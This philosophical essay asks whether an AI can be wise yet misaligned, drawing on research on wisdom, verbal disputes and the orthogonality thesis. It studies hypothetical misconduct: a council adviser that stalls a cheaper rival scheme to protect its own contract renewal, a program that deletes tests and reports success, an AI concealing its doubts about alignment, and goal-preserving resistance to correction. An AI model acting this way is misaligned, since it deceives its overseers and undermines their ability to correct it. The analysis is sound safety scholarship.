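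On Johnson and colleagues' account, a wise person has strategies for solving the problem itself, including rules of thumb such as "avoid the worst case", stories about how events might unfold, and formal procedures such as a doctor's risk score. These strategies often conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost". So a wise person also needs metacognitive strategies to manage the first kind. These help her look for missing information, choose between conflicting rules, and check that the result makes sense. Here they rely on the perspectival metacognition of the common wisdom model, which they take to include deferring to experts.

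They give three examples of wise people. Willa persuades her children, who are arguing about money, to compromise for the sake of their relationship. Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, consults a junior colleague who knows more about a patient's history. Ron, a political consultant who wants his candidate to win an election, imagines that the candidate has lost and asks what might have caused the defeat.

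Johnson and colleagues don't mention what Ron's candidate would do in office. Suppose he plans to sell the town's water company to his brother for a tenth of its value. Ron's exercise would be just as useful, and Ron would be no less wise under the definition. The fraud's adviser does the same exercise when he imagines that the scheme has collapsed and works out which investor talked first.

Willa's wisdom depends on her ends in a way that Ron's does not. To show why people need to check the results of their strategies, Johnson and colleagues say that Willa would question her usual advice if one child were taking advantage of the other. They describe such checks as a safeguard against nonsensical outcomes. But one child taking advantage of another is not nonsensical, and Willa would object because it is unfair.

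Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that wisdom involves more than metacognition, and that most psychological models also include concern for others and the common good, but they leave that concern out of their own definition. They also don't start from good ends when designing machines, partly because people disagree about them. AI alignment means making sure that AI systems pursue the goals their users intend, but users differ over whether happiness matters more than liberty, for example. They may also disagree about whether a machine should try to increase average well-being, total well-being, or the health of the whole biosphere. Johnson and colleagues also worry that building today's values into machines would hold back moral progress, since values have changed so much even in recent history.

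They therefore suggest aligning AI with sound strategies rather than with the "right" values. Institutions such as governments and markets would help reconcile the interests of machines and people, as they already do among people when they work well.

One strategy researchers mention is a bias toward inaction, which means not doing something if it risks harm according to any one of several conflicting human norms. This is cautious, but somebody still has to decide which norms to include, and that is a value judgment. The strategy also works badly when doing nothing is harmful. If the town's adviser rejected every flood wall that might send water into the village downstream, the town would flood. An AI that followed one norm against flooding people's houses and another against letting them flood would have no permitted option. It would need to judge which harm was worse, and the strategy doesn't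 provide a way to do that.

### Whether a wise AI would be benign

Johnson and colleagues ask whether wiser machines might have undesirable goals, as smarter machines might. They answer "perhaps not", because people who are good at wise metacognition tend to care more about the common good, and wise AI might too. Their evidence includes Grossmann's cooperation experiments. But Grossmann's team suggested that stepping back made people cooperate by reminding them of their ideals. If so, we have little reason to expect the same of a machine whose only goal is to calculate pi, since it has no ideals to be reminded of.

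They also suggest that prioritizing the common good may often be the best policy even for a self-interested person, because people deal with the same partners repeatedly and care about their reputations. (The draft that Johnson and colleagues circulated in May 2025 does not include this suggestion.) Such cooperation is strategic, like the fraudster's prompt payments to his first investors, and lasts only as long as it serves the person's interests.

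Bostrom argues that agents with a wide range of final goals would have similar intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, because these help with almost anything. A very powerful machine that calculates pi might therefore cooperate strategically, serving people well for years because that was the best way to keep its computers running. If it later expected to calculate more decimals by destroying the human species, Bostrom says, its behaviour would change immediately, with no warning to an observer who had seen only the earlier years.

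Johnson and colleagues give further reasons to be cautious about using studies of people to infer what wise AI would be like. They point out that shame and guilt help people keep their promises, and that an AI might not share our emotional system. They also think wisdom in AI might be very different from wisdom in people. People use rules of thumb partly because their time and attention are limited, and a machine with much more computing power might think in other ways.

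One of their open questions is whether people could turn wise AI to malicious ends, and whether making AI wiser would reduce this problem or make it worse. On their own definition, it could make it worse. If Ron's candidate is corrupt, the town is better off if Ron is bad at foreseeing how the campaign could go wrong. Wiser AI might still help if it refused to work for such a candidate, but planning a campaign well doesn't include refusing to work on it.

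Johnson and colleagues offer three reassurances. Trying to build wise AI seems better to them than continuing to make AI more capable without making it wiser. They expect AI to remain a tool rather than an independent agent in the medium term. And they think the benefits of wise AI, such as cooperation and safety, will strengthen one another. The second reassurance is in tension with their own remark that AI systems increasingly act as agents in the world, and even a tool can serve a bad user. They conclude that wise AI "must surely be preferable to folly". That is true if the machine's ends are good, or at least harmless. But just as the pensioners would prefer a foolish fraudster, we may prefer a foolish machine if its ends are bad.

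### A machine that questions its goal

Edward Chang, a computer scientist at Stanford, would probably call Ron intelligent rather than wise. In *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), he holds that intelligence means pursuing a given goal as well as possible, whereas wisdom means asking whether anyone should pursue it at all. In his example, someone tells a program to clean up a software project. The program deletes the project's tests, removes inconvenient files and reports success. The project looks tidier, but it no longer has the tests that would reveal when something was broken.

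Chang wants an AI system to settle three things explicitly before it acts:

- how far into the future it will count consequences;
- whose interests it will count;
- which losses nobody could undo or make up for.

The system must record and justify any decision to treat one of these as irrelevant. Chang proposes to enforce this with a four-part software layer above the planner. The first part rewrites the original goal in light of the three considerations. The second checks whether an action is morally admissible. The third handles conflicts between the first two, for instance by choosing a reversible step or referring the matter to people. The fourth lets people revise the rules, except for some that are protected. Chang compares the protected rules to the ropes that held Odysseus to the mast, where he had himself tied because he knew the Sirens' song would change his mind.

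The layer keeps its findings separate instead of adding them into one score. With a single score, the system could offset a bad result on one measure with a good one on another, and achieve a long-term gain by sacrificing people whom nobody had counted. Keeping the findings separate is a sensible precaution, and it would also help a psychologist tell whether the second Paul, who plans to get his mother's house, had judged badly or wanted the wrong thing.

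Chang considers the objection that wisdom is only more intelligence, since a really intelligent agent would look far ahead and think about everyone affected in order to reach its goal. He replies that no amount of skill at making paperclips would lead a machine to ask whether paperclips were worth making. He also appeals to the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom argues that an agent usually has a reason to prevent anyone from changing its present goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it keeps them. This would strengthen Chang's reply, since a more intelligent machine might resist questions about its goal more effectively.

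Chang says he doesn't use "wisdom" as a claim about virtue. He thinks wisdom as a virtue is indispensable as inspiration, but that engineers can't install, measure or audit it. Yet asking whether a goal is worth pursuing requires some standard for judging goals, so a system like Chang's needs to get one from somewhere.

The three considerations aren't enough by themselves, because the fraud's adviser has taken all of them into account. He looks years ahead, knows exactly whom the scheme will ruin, and knows that they will never get their savings back. In Chang's system, the second component would reject the scheme, because it looks for deception and for the exclusion of people whom an action affects. Chang says that the word "moral" in this component's name only labels its topic. The component checks whether an action is admissible under "legitimate governance" and doesn't compute moral truth.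 The standard therefore comes from the people who have authority over the system, and from the procedures they use to revise its rules.

People in authority can have bad ends too. Chang discusses an employee who discovers that her institution is defrauding the public, but whose chain of command forbids her to disclose it. He thinks a wise system in this situation should test whether the authority is legitimate instead of simply obeying it. The system should ask whether the authority followed proper procedure, whether it is really accountable, and whether there are signs that wrongdoers have captured it. He admits that this test won't settle every case.

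But a system can't tell whether wrongdoers have captured an institution without some idea of what counts as wrongdoing, so to apply the test well it would need some of the judgement about ends that Chang hoped to leave to people. If it left all those judgements to people, it would be only as good as they were. His proposal therefore falls between the neutral and demanding senses of wisdom. A machine that never questions its goal wouldn't count as wise, but one that questions its goal and reaches the wrong answer could. Chang hasn't yet tested the design, and his cases only illustrate why someone might want it.

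### Giving machines a good character

Other researchers do want machines to have virtues. Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, argue that Aristotle's ethics suits machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve through experience, because Aristotle thought people acquire virtues through practice. He said that young people lack practical wisdom because it requires familiarity with particular cases. Berberich and Diepold infer that a machine can't have it either until it has learned from realistic data. They suggest it could learn from other people's reactions, from reviewing its own past actions, and from watching people of good character.

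Berberich and Diepold doubt that engineers could add an ethics module to a finished system, because they agree with Aristotle that virtue is the excellent use of all one's mental abilities. This view counts against designs like Chang's, in which one part of the system plans and another judges. They also claim that imitating good people could solve the problem of giving machines human values, and that a machine with temperance and friendship towards humans would not try to improve itself without limit.

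If this worked, a machine would acquire good ends along with good judgement, as people do on Aristotle's account. But people also learn fraud through practice and imitation. What a machine learns will depend on whom it imitates, and residents of Carinthia nominated as wise some people the researchers would never have chosen.

Berberich and Diepold set aside whether a machine would really be moral. For practical purposes, they are willing to call it moral if people who deal with it can't distinguish its moral behaviour from a human's. The fraudster would pass this test during the months when he was paying everyone on time. Johnson and colleagues see a similar problem in how engineers usually train AI systems, by rewarding their outputs and not the reasoning that produced them. They point out that an output may please a human judge for the wrong reasons. A system trained this way could reproduce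 a wise person's decisions without being wise.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) makes a more recent case for cultivating virtues in AI. The team includes researchers from universities and from the AI companies Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that a system can obey every rule without being wise, and that most alignment work aims only to prevent harm. They want AI that also helps people flourish.

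Laukkonen and colleagues mention two existing techniques that could help. In character training, for which they cite Anthropic, developers train a model to have dispositions such as curiosity and honesty. In Constitutional AI, a model criticizes its own answers against written principles, and developers use the results to train it further. They say that developers have so far used such techniques mainly for safety but could also use them to encourage virtues.

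AI researchers acknowledge that a model can learn a different objective from the one its developers intended if the two happened to coincide during training. Suppose developers reward a model for honest answers, and the graders are nearly always right. The model might learn to tell the truth, or to say whatever the graders believe. It would earn almost the same rewards either way, and the developers would see the difference only when the graders were wrong. So good behavior in training is some evidence that a model has the character its developers wanted, but not proof.

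Laukkonen and colleagues also have to say what flourishing is. They leave much of this to users and communities, because they don't want a machine to impose one idea of the good life on everybody. But they don't think AI should satisfy preferences whether or not they are appropriate, and they require it to remain safe. A fraudster who said he would flourish by cheating pensioners would presumably get no help. Somebody other than the user therefore has to decide which ideas of flourishing are unacceptable, so their theory, like Sternberg's, needs a standard for the common good.

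### Scoring models for practical wisdom

Studies of existing AI systems offer only limited evidence about whether skill and good ends go together. Chang notes that large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, are far more capable than they were three years ago but still flatter their users and make things up. Laukkonen and colleagues report that the first such models refused almost no harmful requests, while contemporary ones refuse more than 97%. Together, these observations suggest that models behave better when developers train them to, and that better behaviour doesn't come automatically with greater ability. But a model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may only have learned to refuse, so neither observation is much evidence about its ends or its wisdom.

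In *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas*, Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos (2026) scored nine families of large language models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, for practical wisdom. They wrote seven everyday dilemmas with five possible responses to each, and had the models rank the responses from most to least ethically preferable. In one dilemma, a colleague has made a mistake in a spreadsheet and asks you to keep quiet about it. The responses range from reporting the mistake at once to leaving the report as it is.

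The researchers had already ranked the responses by how well they expressed each of five virtues: practical wisdom, justice, truthfulness, courage and temperance. They kept a ranking only if more than 100 people had looked at it and at least 95% had agreed with it. A model scored 100 for a dilemma if its ranking matched the one for practical wisdom, and 0 if its ranking was the reverse. Swapping the top two responses would lower a perfect score by 5 points, and swapping the first and last would lower it by 80. A model that ranked the responses at random would score 50 on average.

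| Virtue | Average score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical wisdom | 90.4 | 87.4 (Llama) | 93.4 (Qwen) |
| Truthfulness | 82.3 | 78.8 (DeepSeek) | 86.0 (Claude) |
| Justice | 80.5 | 74.1 (DeepSeek) | 83.8 (MiniMax) |
| Courage | 78.0 | 72.1 (DeepSeek) | 83.1 (Claude) |
| Temperance | 76.9 | 72.0 (MiniMax) | 82.3 (GPT) |

Every model scored higher for practical wisdom than for any other virtue. DeepSeek, for example, scored 89.8 for practical wisdom and 74.1 for justice. The scoring method could produce this pattern by itself, because the bold response to a dilemma is often not the restrained one, and a model then can't match the rankings for both courage and temperance. Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos suggest that the models did well on practical wisdom because their training leads them to prefer balanced answers. The pattern may therefore not be evidence against Aristotle's view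 that nobody could be wise without the other virtues. The differences between models in practical wisdom are small compared with the margins of error, which were as large as 4 or 5 points either way.

The researchers say their scores don't show that the models have virtues. They also note that people may have agreed with the proposed rankings partly because they saw those rankings before giving their own opinions. A more basic problem is that the models were instructed not to explain their answers, so nobody scored their reasoning. Johnson and colleagues say that any test of wisdom must judge the reasoning as well as the outcome. Collecting explanations would help, but Johnson and colleagues also cite evidence that models' explanations don't always match the reasoning behind their answers.

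The questionnaire does not measure ends either. It shows that the models can predict fairly well which responses people regard as wise, and the fraud's adviser could do that too. He knows that people approve of someone who corrects a mistake tactfully, which helps him seem trustworthy. To learn more, researchers would have to observe what the models do when nobody has told them they are answering a question about ethics.

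Researchers could also test whether good reasoning can serve a bad end by asking a model to do Ron's job. It would advise two candidates in similar elections, one honest and the other planning to loot the town, and raters would score its reasoning without knowing which candidate it was for. If the model refused to help the second candidate, or advised him badly, the researchers would need to find out whether it had judged that he shouldn't win or had only reacted to a word such as "loot". If it advised both equally well, this would show that the reasoning skills Johnson and colleagues want in AI can serve bad ends, but not that the model had bad ends itself, because the end would be the candidate's.

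## Whether "wise but misaligned AI" is a contradiction

Suppose the town council replaces its adviser with an AI system. The system predicts which streets will flood, reports when it is unsure, and considers how each proposal will affect shopkeepers, tenants and the village downstream. But its developers rewarded it during training whenever a council renewed its contract, and renewal has become its goal. It usually gives excellent advice, because councils that get excellent advice renew. Then an engineer proposes a cheap drainage scheme that the council could run without any software. The system gives the council several plausible reasons to delay the decision until after the renewal date.

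The council would reject this goal if it knew, so the system is misaligned. Nadia, a councillor, says the system is wise but misaligned. Her colleague Peter says this is a contradiction, because a wise adviser would care about the town.

### Dropping the word

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because people disagree about what an expression means. In an example he borrows from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once people distinguish the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

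People often can't say exactly what they mean by a word, so Chalmers proposes a test that doesn't rely on definitions. The two sides stop using the word and look for a sentence they still disagree about that was part of their original dispute. If they were arguing about whether Pluto is a planet, they may agree about its size, its orbit and everything else once they can't say "planet", which means their dispute was verbal. If they were arguing about whether someone is a murderer, they can usually still disagree about what he did.

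Nadia and Peter therefore have to describe the system without the word "wise". They agree that it forecasts floods well and understands how residents will react. They also agree that its goal is renewal, that it will mislead the council when renewal is at stake, and that nobody should rely on it for the drainage decision. If they have nothing to add, their disagreement was only about the word.

But Peter might add that a system with such a goal couldn't go on judging the town's affairs well for long, and Nadia might deny it. Peter's claim doesn't contain the word "wise", and whether it is true depends on the system. So a dispute about "wise but misaligned AI" can be verbal for one pair of people and real for another. Chalmers says that, in general, whether a dispute is verbal depends on what the people in it already agree about.

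For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests replacing the word with numbered versions. Here, *wise-1* is the neutral sense and *wise-2* the demanding one. The council's system is wise-1 but not wise-2. Nadia and Peter can now ask whether wise-1 systems are usually also wise-2, and whether it is worth building a system that is only wise-1.

Agreement can be merely verbal too. The council may have voted unanimously to buy "a wise AI" when half its members meant foresight and the other half meant goodwill. Psychologists, philosophers and engineers who all say that AI should be wise could also mean different things by "wise".

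The test is limited when people disagree about values. Suppose Peter says that the system's goal is a bad one, and Nadia replies that goals are only ever bad from somebody's point of view. If they can't use "bad", "wrong", "ought" or similar words, they may be unable to state their disagreement, even though they agree about all the other facts. Chalmers thinks such disputes may have reached "bedrock", a concept so basic that nobody can clarify it in simpler terms, so he doesn't conclude that they are verbal. Aristotle's argument depends on a claim of this kind, that people can be mistaken about what is worth pursuing, and banning the word "wise" doesn't settle whether that claim is true.

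### Words as prizes

Cohnitz (2020) points out in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute seems to be to declare it over. Yet Nadia and Peter may want to go on, because "wise" is a word of praise and each cares who receives it.

The American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson explained this in his 1938 essay "Persuasive Definitions", reprinted in *Facts and Values*. He imagines a community where "culture" means being widely read and familiar with the arts. People admire cultured people, and over time the word itself comes to arouse admiration. One man thinks reading matters only if it develops imaginative sensitivity, so he announces that imaginative sensitivity is the "true meaning" of culture. Nobody had used the word quite that way before, but he hopes people will transfer their admiration to the new meaning.

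A persuasive definition changes what a word describes but keeps the praise or blame attached to it. Stevenson compares such words to prizes that each person tries to award to the qualities they prefer. "Wisdom" is well suited to such redefinition. Aberdein's *Persuasive Definition* (1997) lists it with "socialism", "poetry" and "beauty" as words with so many slightly different meanings that a speaker has to specify one to say anything definite.

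Either definition of wisdom can be used to persuade, because calling someone wise is praise. When Sternberg says that nobody can be wise without positive ethical values, he denies that praise to able but selfish leaders. If a company trains a system to weigh viewpoints and admit uncertainty, and then advertises it as wise, many customers will assume that it also means well, since people who imagine a wise person usually imagine a benevolent one.

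Stevenson doesn't condemn all persuasion. He allows that the nineteenth-century critics who said Alexander Pope was "not a poet" may have been drawing attention to real differences between Pope's work and Shakespeare's or Milton's, which readers had overlooked. But he insists on separating persuasion from rational demonstration. Calling Pope "not a poet" doesn't change his lines, and Peter tells the council nothing new about its system by refusing to call it wise.

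He also exempts definitions offered only to mark a distinction, without suggesting that they are the only legitimate way to classify things. Johnson and colleagues' definition is probably exempt, because they acknowledge that other psychologists define wisdom differently, but the same definition printed on a product's packaging would not be.

### What the contradiction rules out

In Peter's sense of "wise", no AI system can be wise and have bad ends. This doesn't make the council any safer, because the system that delays the drainage scheme is still possible, though Peter will call it clever instead of wise.

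Knowledge works the same way. People can only know what is true, so "false knowledge" is a contradiction. Nobody can know that Sydney is the capital of Australia, because it isn't, but plenty of people believe it, and some are certain of it. It would be silly to argue that an encyclopedia can't contain mistakes because it contains knowledge and knowledge is never false. We would have to check the entries before calling them all knowledge.

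"Misaligned", like "wise", needs careful definition. A misaligned system pursues ends that its designers or the people it affects would reject, but those people may be wrong. In *aidalahlou's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, aidalahlou asks whether anyone has seriously considered a "wise-yet-misaligned" superintelligence, one misaligned "for the better" that sometimes refuses what people ask because their demands are unreasonable or bad.

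A wise but misaligned AI is easy to imagine on a small scale. If a man selling shares in a nonexistent company bought an AI adviser, and it refused to draft a reassuring letter to his investors, he would reject its ends, though his investors would not.

| System | In the neutral sense | In the demanding sense |
|---|---|---|
| Advises the council well, but only to get its contract renewed | Wise, and misaligned with the council | Clever, and misaligned with the council |
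| Helps the fraudster skilfully because he is its owner | Wise, aligned with him, misaligned with the pensioners | Clever, aligned with him, misaligned with the pensioners |
| Judges well, has good ends, and refuses to help the fraudster | Wise, and misaligned with him | Wise, and misaligned with him |

The third system is wise and misaligned even on the demanding definition. So "wise but misaligned" is a contradiction only if "misaligned" means "having bad ends", as Peter assumed.

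*A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, another post on the forum, argues that an AI good at philosophy might realize that it shouldn't be highly certain that it ought to align with humans, and might hide this belief. If its ends really were better than ours, it could be wise in the demanding sense while deceiving us. This possibility is less comforting than it sounds, because the council couldn't distinguish such a system from one hiding a worse goal. The system could also be sincere and mistaken, like the Crusaders who thought they knew better than the people they set out to convert.

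### An argument that changes meaning halfway

The two senses of "wise" do most damage when someone uses both in one argument. The council's supplier might say:

1. We have trained this system until it is wise.
2. The wise have good ends.
3. So this system has good ends.
4. So this system is safe.

The first two statements can both be true. The first is true in the neutral sense of "wise", because the supplier has tested the system's foresight, humility and grasp of different viewpoints. The second is true by definition in the demanding sense. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because "wise" changes meaning between the two statements, a mistake philosophers call equivocation.

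Keeping to one meaning exposes what is missing:

| Meaning of "wise" throughout | Statement 1 | Statement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | The tests support it | Needs evidence that good reasoners have good ends |
| Demanding | Needs evidence about this system's ends | True by definition |

In the demanding sense, the argument gives the council no reason to trust the system, because the council would have to know that the system had good ends before it could accept statement 1.

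If "wise" is used in the neutral sense, the argument needs the empirical premise that AI systems trained to reason well nearly always come to have good ends. This might be true, though the studies of people give it only modest support.

"Nearly always" also needs a number. If 90 of every 100 systems that pass the supplier's tests have good ends, that may be reassuring for a system that advises on car parks, but much less so for one that runs the emergency services. The other ten will be hard to catch, because they passed the same tests and so reason as well as the rest.

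Statement 4 needs separate support because an adviser with good ends can still be wrong. For example, the town's human adviser wanted to keep houses dry but sent the water into the next village.

Johnson and colleagues treat the goals of wise AI as an open question and offer evidence, rather than arguing in this way. But readers can easily supply the missing sense of "wise". According to the Alignment Forum post *Summary*, the paper's highlights include the claims that better metacognition would make wise AI "cooperative in pursuing shared goals" and safe in avoiding catastrophic failures. The first claim assumes that the system and its users share goals. Better metacognition might prevent failures that come from bad reasoning, such as not noticing that a situation is unfamiliar, but it wouldn't obviously prevent a failure that the system was trying to cause.

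In the LessWrong discussion of the same post, *Summary*, one commenter complains that the paper doesn't grapple with the larger alignment problem. The discussion also contains a statement of the neutral view, that wisdom here is "an aid to fulfilling your values, not a definition of those values". Such an aid is as useful to the fraudster, or to a system whose value is renewal, as it is to people with good values.

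Others seem to treat wisdom and alignment as separate without saying so. *Finding the Wisdom to Build Safe AI* describes a plan in which AI safety researchers become wiser and then, with luck, create "wise, aligned AI that is safe". If wisdom required good ends by definition, "aligned" would be almost redundant.

### Whether bad ends would spoil a machine's judgement

Instead of appealing to his definition, Peter would do better to argue that the system's bad goal will damage its judgement about the town. Unlike the definition, this claim can turn out to be false. Aristotle held that vice hides the truth about what is worth pursuing, and Peter's argument would extend that to practical matters in general.

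It predicts particular mistakes. The council's system has no reason to attend to people who can't affect renewal, so it may not notice that the poorest tenants are moving away until the school loses a class. Or, if its developers reward it for sounding sincere, it may come to treat its excuses for delaying the drainage scheme as true, because that may be the easiest way to sound sincere. It would then plan for next winter on the assumption that the old drains will hold.

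Researchers could look for such mistakes by building two copies of a system and giving only one the renewal goal. Each copy would make 200 forecasts about the town, half of them on matters that don't affect renewal, and the researchers would check them against what happened. Suppose both copies get 80 of the 100 unrelated forecasts right, but on the other 100 the copy with the renewal goal gets only 60 right while its twin still gets 80. This would fit Peter's prediction, but it would also fit the view that the system judges well and is lying.

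To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have to find out which forecasts the system uses in its own planning. If it tells the council that the drains will hold but moves its own servers upstairs, its judgement is fine.

Even if Aristotle's claim is true of people, it may not apply to machines. He attributed the damage to pleasure and pain, and a machine may feel neither. People like Ruth also deceive themselves because they want to think well of themselves, and a machine might not have that motive.

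The hardest case for Peter is a system that can predict what good people would say about a new situation. Developers could train it on thousands of verdicts from people whom nearly everyone considers decent and sensible, but it need not share their ends. Before each council meeting, it would predict that a good adviser would approve the drainage scheme at once, and use this prediction to work out which objections to the scheme sounded most like a good adviser's.

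Aristotle said that what is best is evident only to a good person. A misaligned AI that knew what is best would know it second-hand, as a tone-deaf person can learn from a musical friend which notes are flat. Language models can already rank responses to everyday dilemmas much as people do.

Peter could answer that the system can borrow a verdict only where good people have already judged a similar case. When the town faces something new, the system has to extrapolate, and it may go wrong where a good person would see what mattered. This prediction is sensible, and researchers could test it by comparing the system's performance on familiar and unfamiliar cases. But good people also disagree about unfamiliar cases, and a system that had learned which features of a situation good people respond to, as well as their verdicts, might extrapolate fairly well.

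Peter could also say that the system predicts the right verdict without understanding why it is right, like the mimic who can't speak Spanish. Even if that is true, its lack of understanding causes no practical mistakes if its forecasts, plans and predictions are as accurate as a good person's. He is then no longer predicting anything about the town and has gone back to saying what he requires before he will call something wise.

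### The charge against arguments for AI risk

Some philosophers think that people who warn about AI have made the supplier's mistake in reverse. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reconstruct what they take to be the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. Its premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals, which is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

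Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. In the premise about control, it means general intelligence, the whole range of human abilities raised to a higher level. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, skill in reaching a given goal.

They then apply each meaning of intelligence consistently throughout the argument. If intelligence is general, they say, it should include the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them, as people do, so the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful. If it is only instrumental, it is unclear why the system would be dangerous. Programs already play chess far better than people without endangering anyone, because they consider only the board.

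A chess program could become dangerous if it considered things beyond the board, such as its electricity supply or how to weaken its opponent. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to assume that it would stop there. Their example is a much improved Go program. According to people who warn about AI, this program could realize that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. But the same people assume it would never realize that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things matter more than Go.

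Their argument should appeal to Peter, though they don't put it in terms of wisdom. They suspect that any reasoning broad enough to run a town would be broad enough to question its own purpose.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent system could reflect on its final goal, but like Bostrom he expects it to keep that goal, because its present goal is its only standard for judging the alternatives. If a system that makes paperclips considered protecting ecosystems instead, it would judge both options by how many paperclips they led to.

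Häggström gives one kind of exception. In his example, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip maximizer adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, and promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximizer agrees. The maximizer would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

He answers the point about the Go program by distinguishing two senses of "accessible". A superintelligent program could certainly *consider* the thought that killing everyone has negative utility, but whether it would *accept* the thought depends on whether the thought is true. More intelligence makes false beliefs less likely, such as the belief that the moon is made of green cheese. The thought is false if "utility" means games won. If it means pleasure minus suffering, the program could see that the thought is true and still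 not care.

One of the authors had asked for criticism on LessWrong, in a thread called *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, and some readers made a similar reply. One pointed out that the orthogonality thesis concerns an agent's goals and not its beliefs about ethics, so a system could know that making paperclips was wrong and still make them. Another imagined an agent that answers quiz questions about suffering correctly but cares only about Go. Such a system resembles the adviser who knows what the pensioners will go through and isn't moved by it.

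The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip maker couldn't discover that another goal was better. Häggström answered that if it changed goals for that reason, its goal had never really been to maximize paperclips, only to make them until it found something worthier to do. This reply shows fairly convincingly that a broadly intelligent system could keep a narrow goal, but it is weaker as an account of what such a system would do.

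This resembles Peter's claim that anyone who does wrong was never really wise. Häggström himself admits that it is somewhat circular. If we drop the word "goal", we can still ask whether a system that starts out making paperclips would keep making them after thinking very hard about what to do.

Häggström grants that a misaligned AI might stop pursuing its goal if three claims were all true. There would have to be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover them, and any such agent that discovered them would have to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. If each claim had an even chance of being true and the claims were independent, the combination would have one chance in eight, though these figures are only an illustration and the claims are probably not independent. Häggström is sceptical of the combination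 but doesn't rule it out. He concludes that this possibility lowers the risk from AI without removing it.

Even if all three claims were true, we might not be safe. Häggström cites Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that the true morality is to produce as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligent system that followed this morality would have a strong reason to convert all available matter, including human beings, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. It would be wise in the demanding sense, and its good ends would lead it to kill us even if it made no mistakes.

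Müller and Cannon were right to ask for one meaning throughout, but their charge doesn't remove the danger. Even without the word "intelligence", we can ask whether a system able to escape human control would revise a bad goal. Müller and Cannon themselves say that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly. The council's system is a small-scale example, and it doesn't need to be superintelligent.

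*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the modest claim that intelligence and bad goals *can* go together, then rely on a stronger claim about how likely hostile AI is. Nadia could make the same mistake. She is right that "wise but misaligned" is coherent in the neutral sense, but showing that a wise villain is conceivable doesn't show that the next system we buy will be one.

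### Choosing a definition

Chalmers thinks some questions about words matter. For example, what counts as torture is partly a verbal question, but the answer can affect how people treat the act. He borrows the phrase "the ethics of terminology" for questions about what words *ought* to mean. What "wise" ought to mean is such a question when a council is deciding how far to trust a machine.

The best reason to use "wise" in the demanding sense, which requires good ends, is that it reserves the praise for systems that deserve it. If most buyers will take the word to imply goodwill, a supplier shouldn't call a system wise before anyone has checked its ends. Using the demanding sense would also remind developers that good reasoning alone doesn't make a system finished.

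Defining wisdom to require good ends has drawbacks, though. It makes "wise" a more valuable label, and so more tempting to claim. Nobody could certify a system as wise without first settling which ends are good, and Sternberg's critics have shown how hard that is. The definition also leaves "clever" as the word for everything else, including a system that can predict what a good adviser would want for the town, and calling such a system "merely clever" hardly sounds like a warning.

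With the neutral sense of "wise," Nadia can warn that "this system is wise and its ends are bad," whereas Peter has to treat that sentence as nonsense and find another way to raise the alarm. The neutral sense also suits researchers who want to score reasoning and ends separately. Its drawback is that "wise" still sounds like praise, whatever the speaker intends.

Aberdein thinks persuasive definitions are legitimate only if the speaker makes clear which theory the new meaning comes from and justifies it, so that listeners recognize the definition as persuasive. The speaker should also explain why they are using the old word instead of inventing a new one. Johnson and colleagues define their term openly and can point to a body of psychological research that uses "wisdom" in similar ways. An advertisement for "your wise assistant" doesn't meet Aberdein's standard, because it doesn't explain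 or justify its use of "wise".

For a decision like the council's, it would be better to apply Chalmers's test in advance and leave out the word "wise". The supplier would report separately on how well the system reasons and what evidence there is about its ends. Here, it would report that the system forecasts floods very well and that nobody has found out what ends it pursues. Nadia and Peter could both accept that, and would probably both vote to ask the engineer about the drains.
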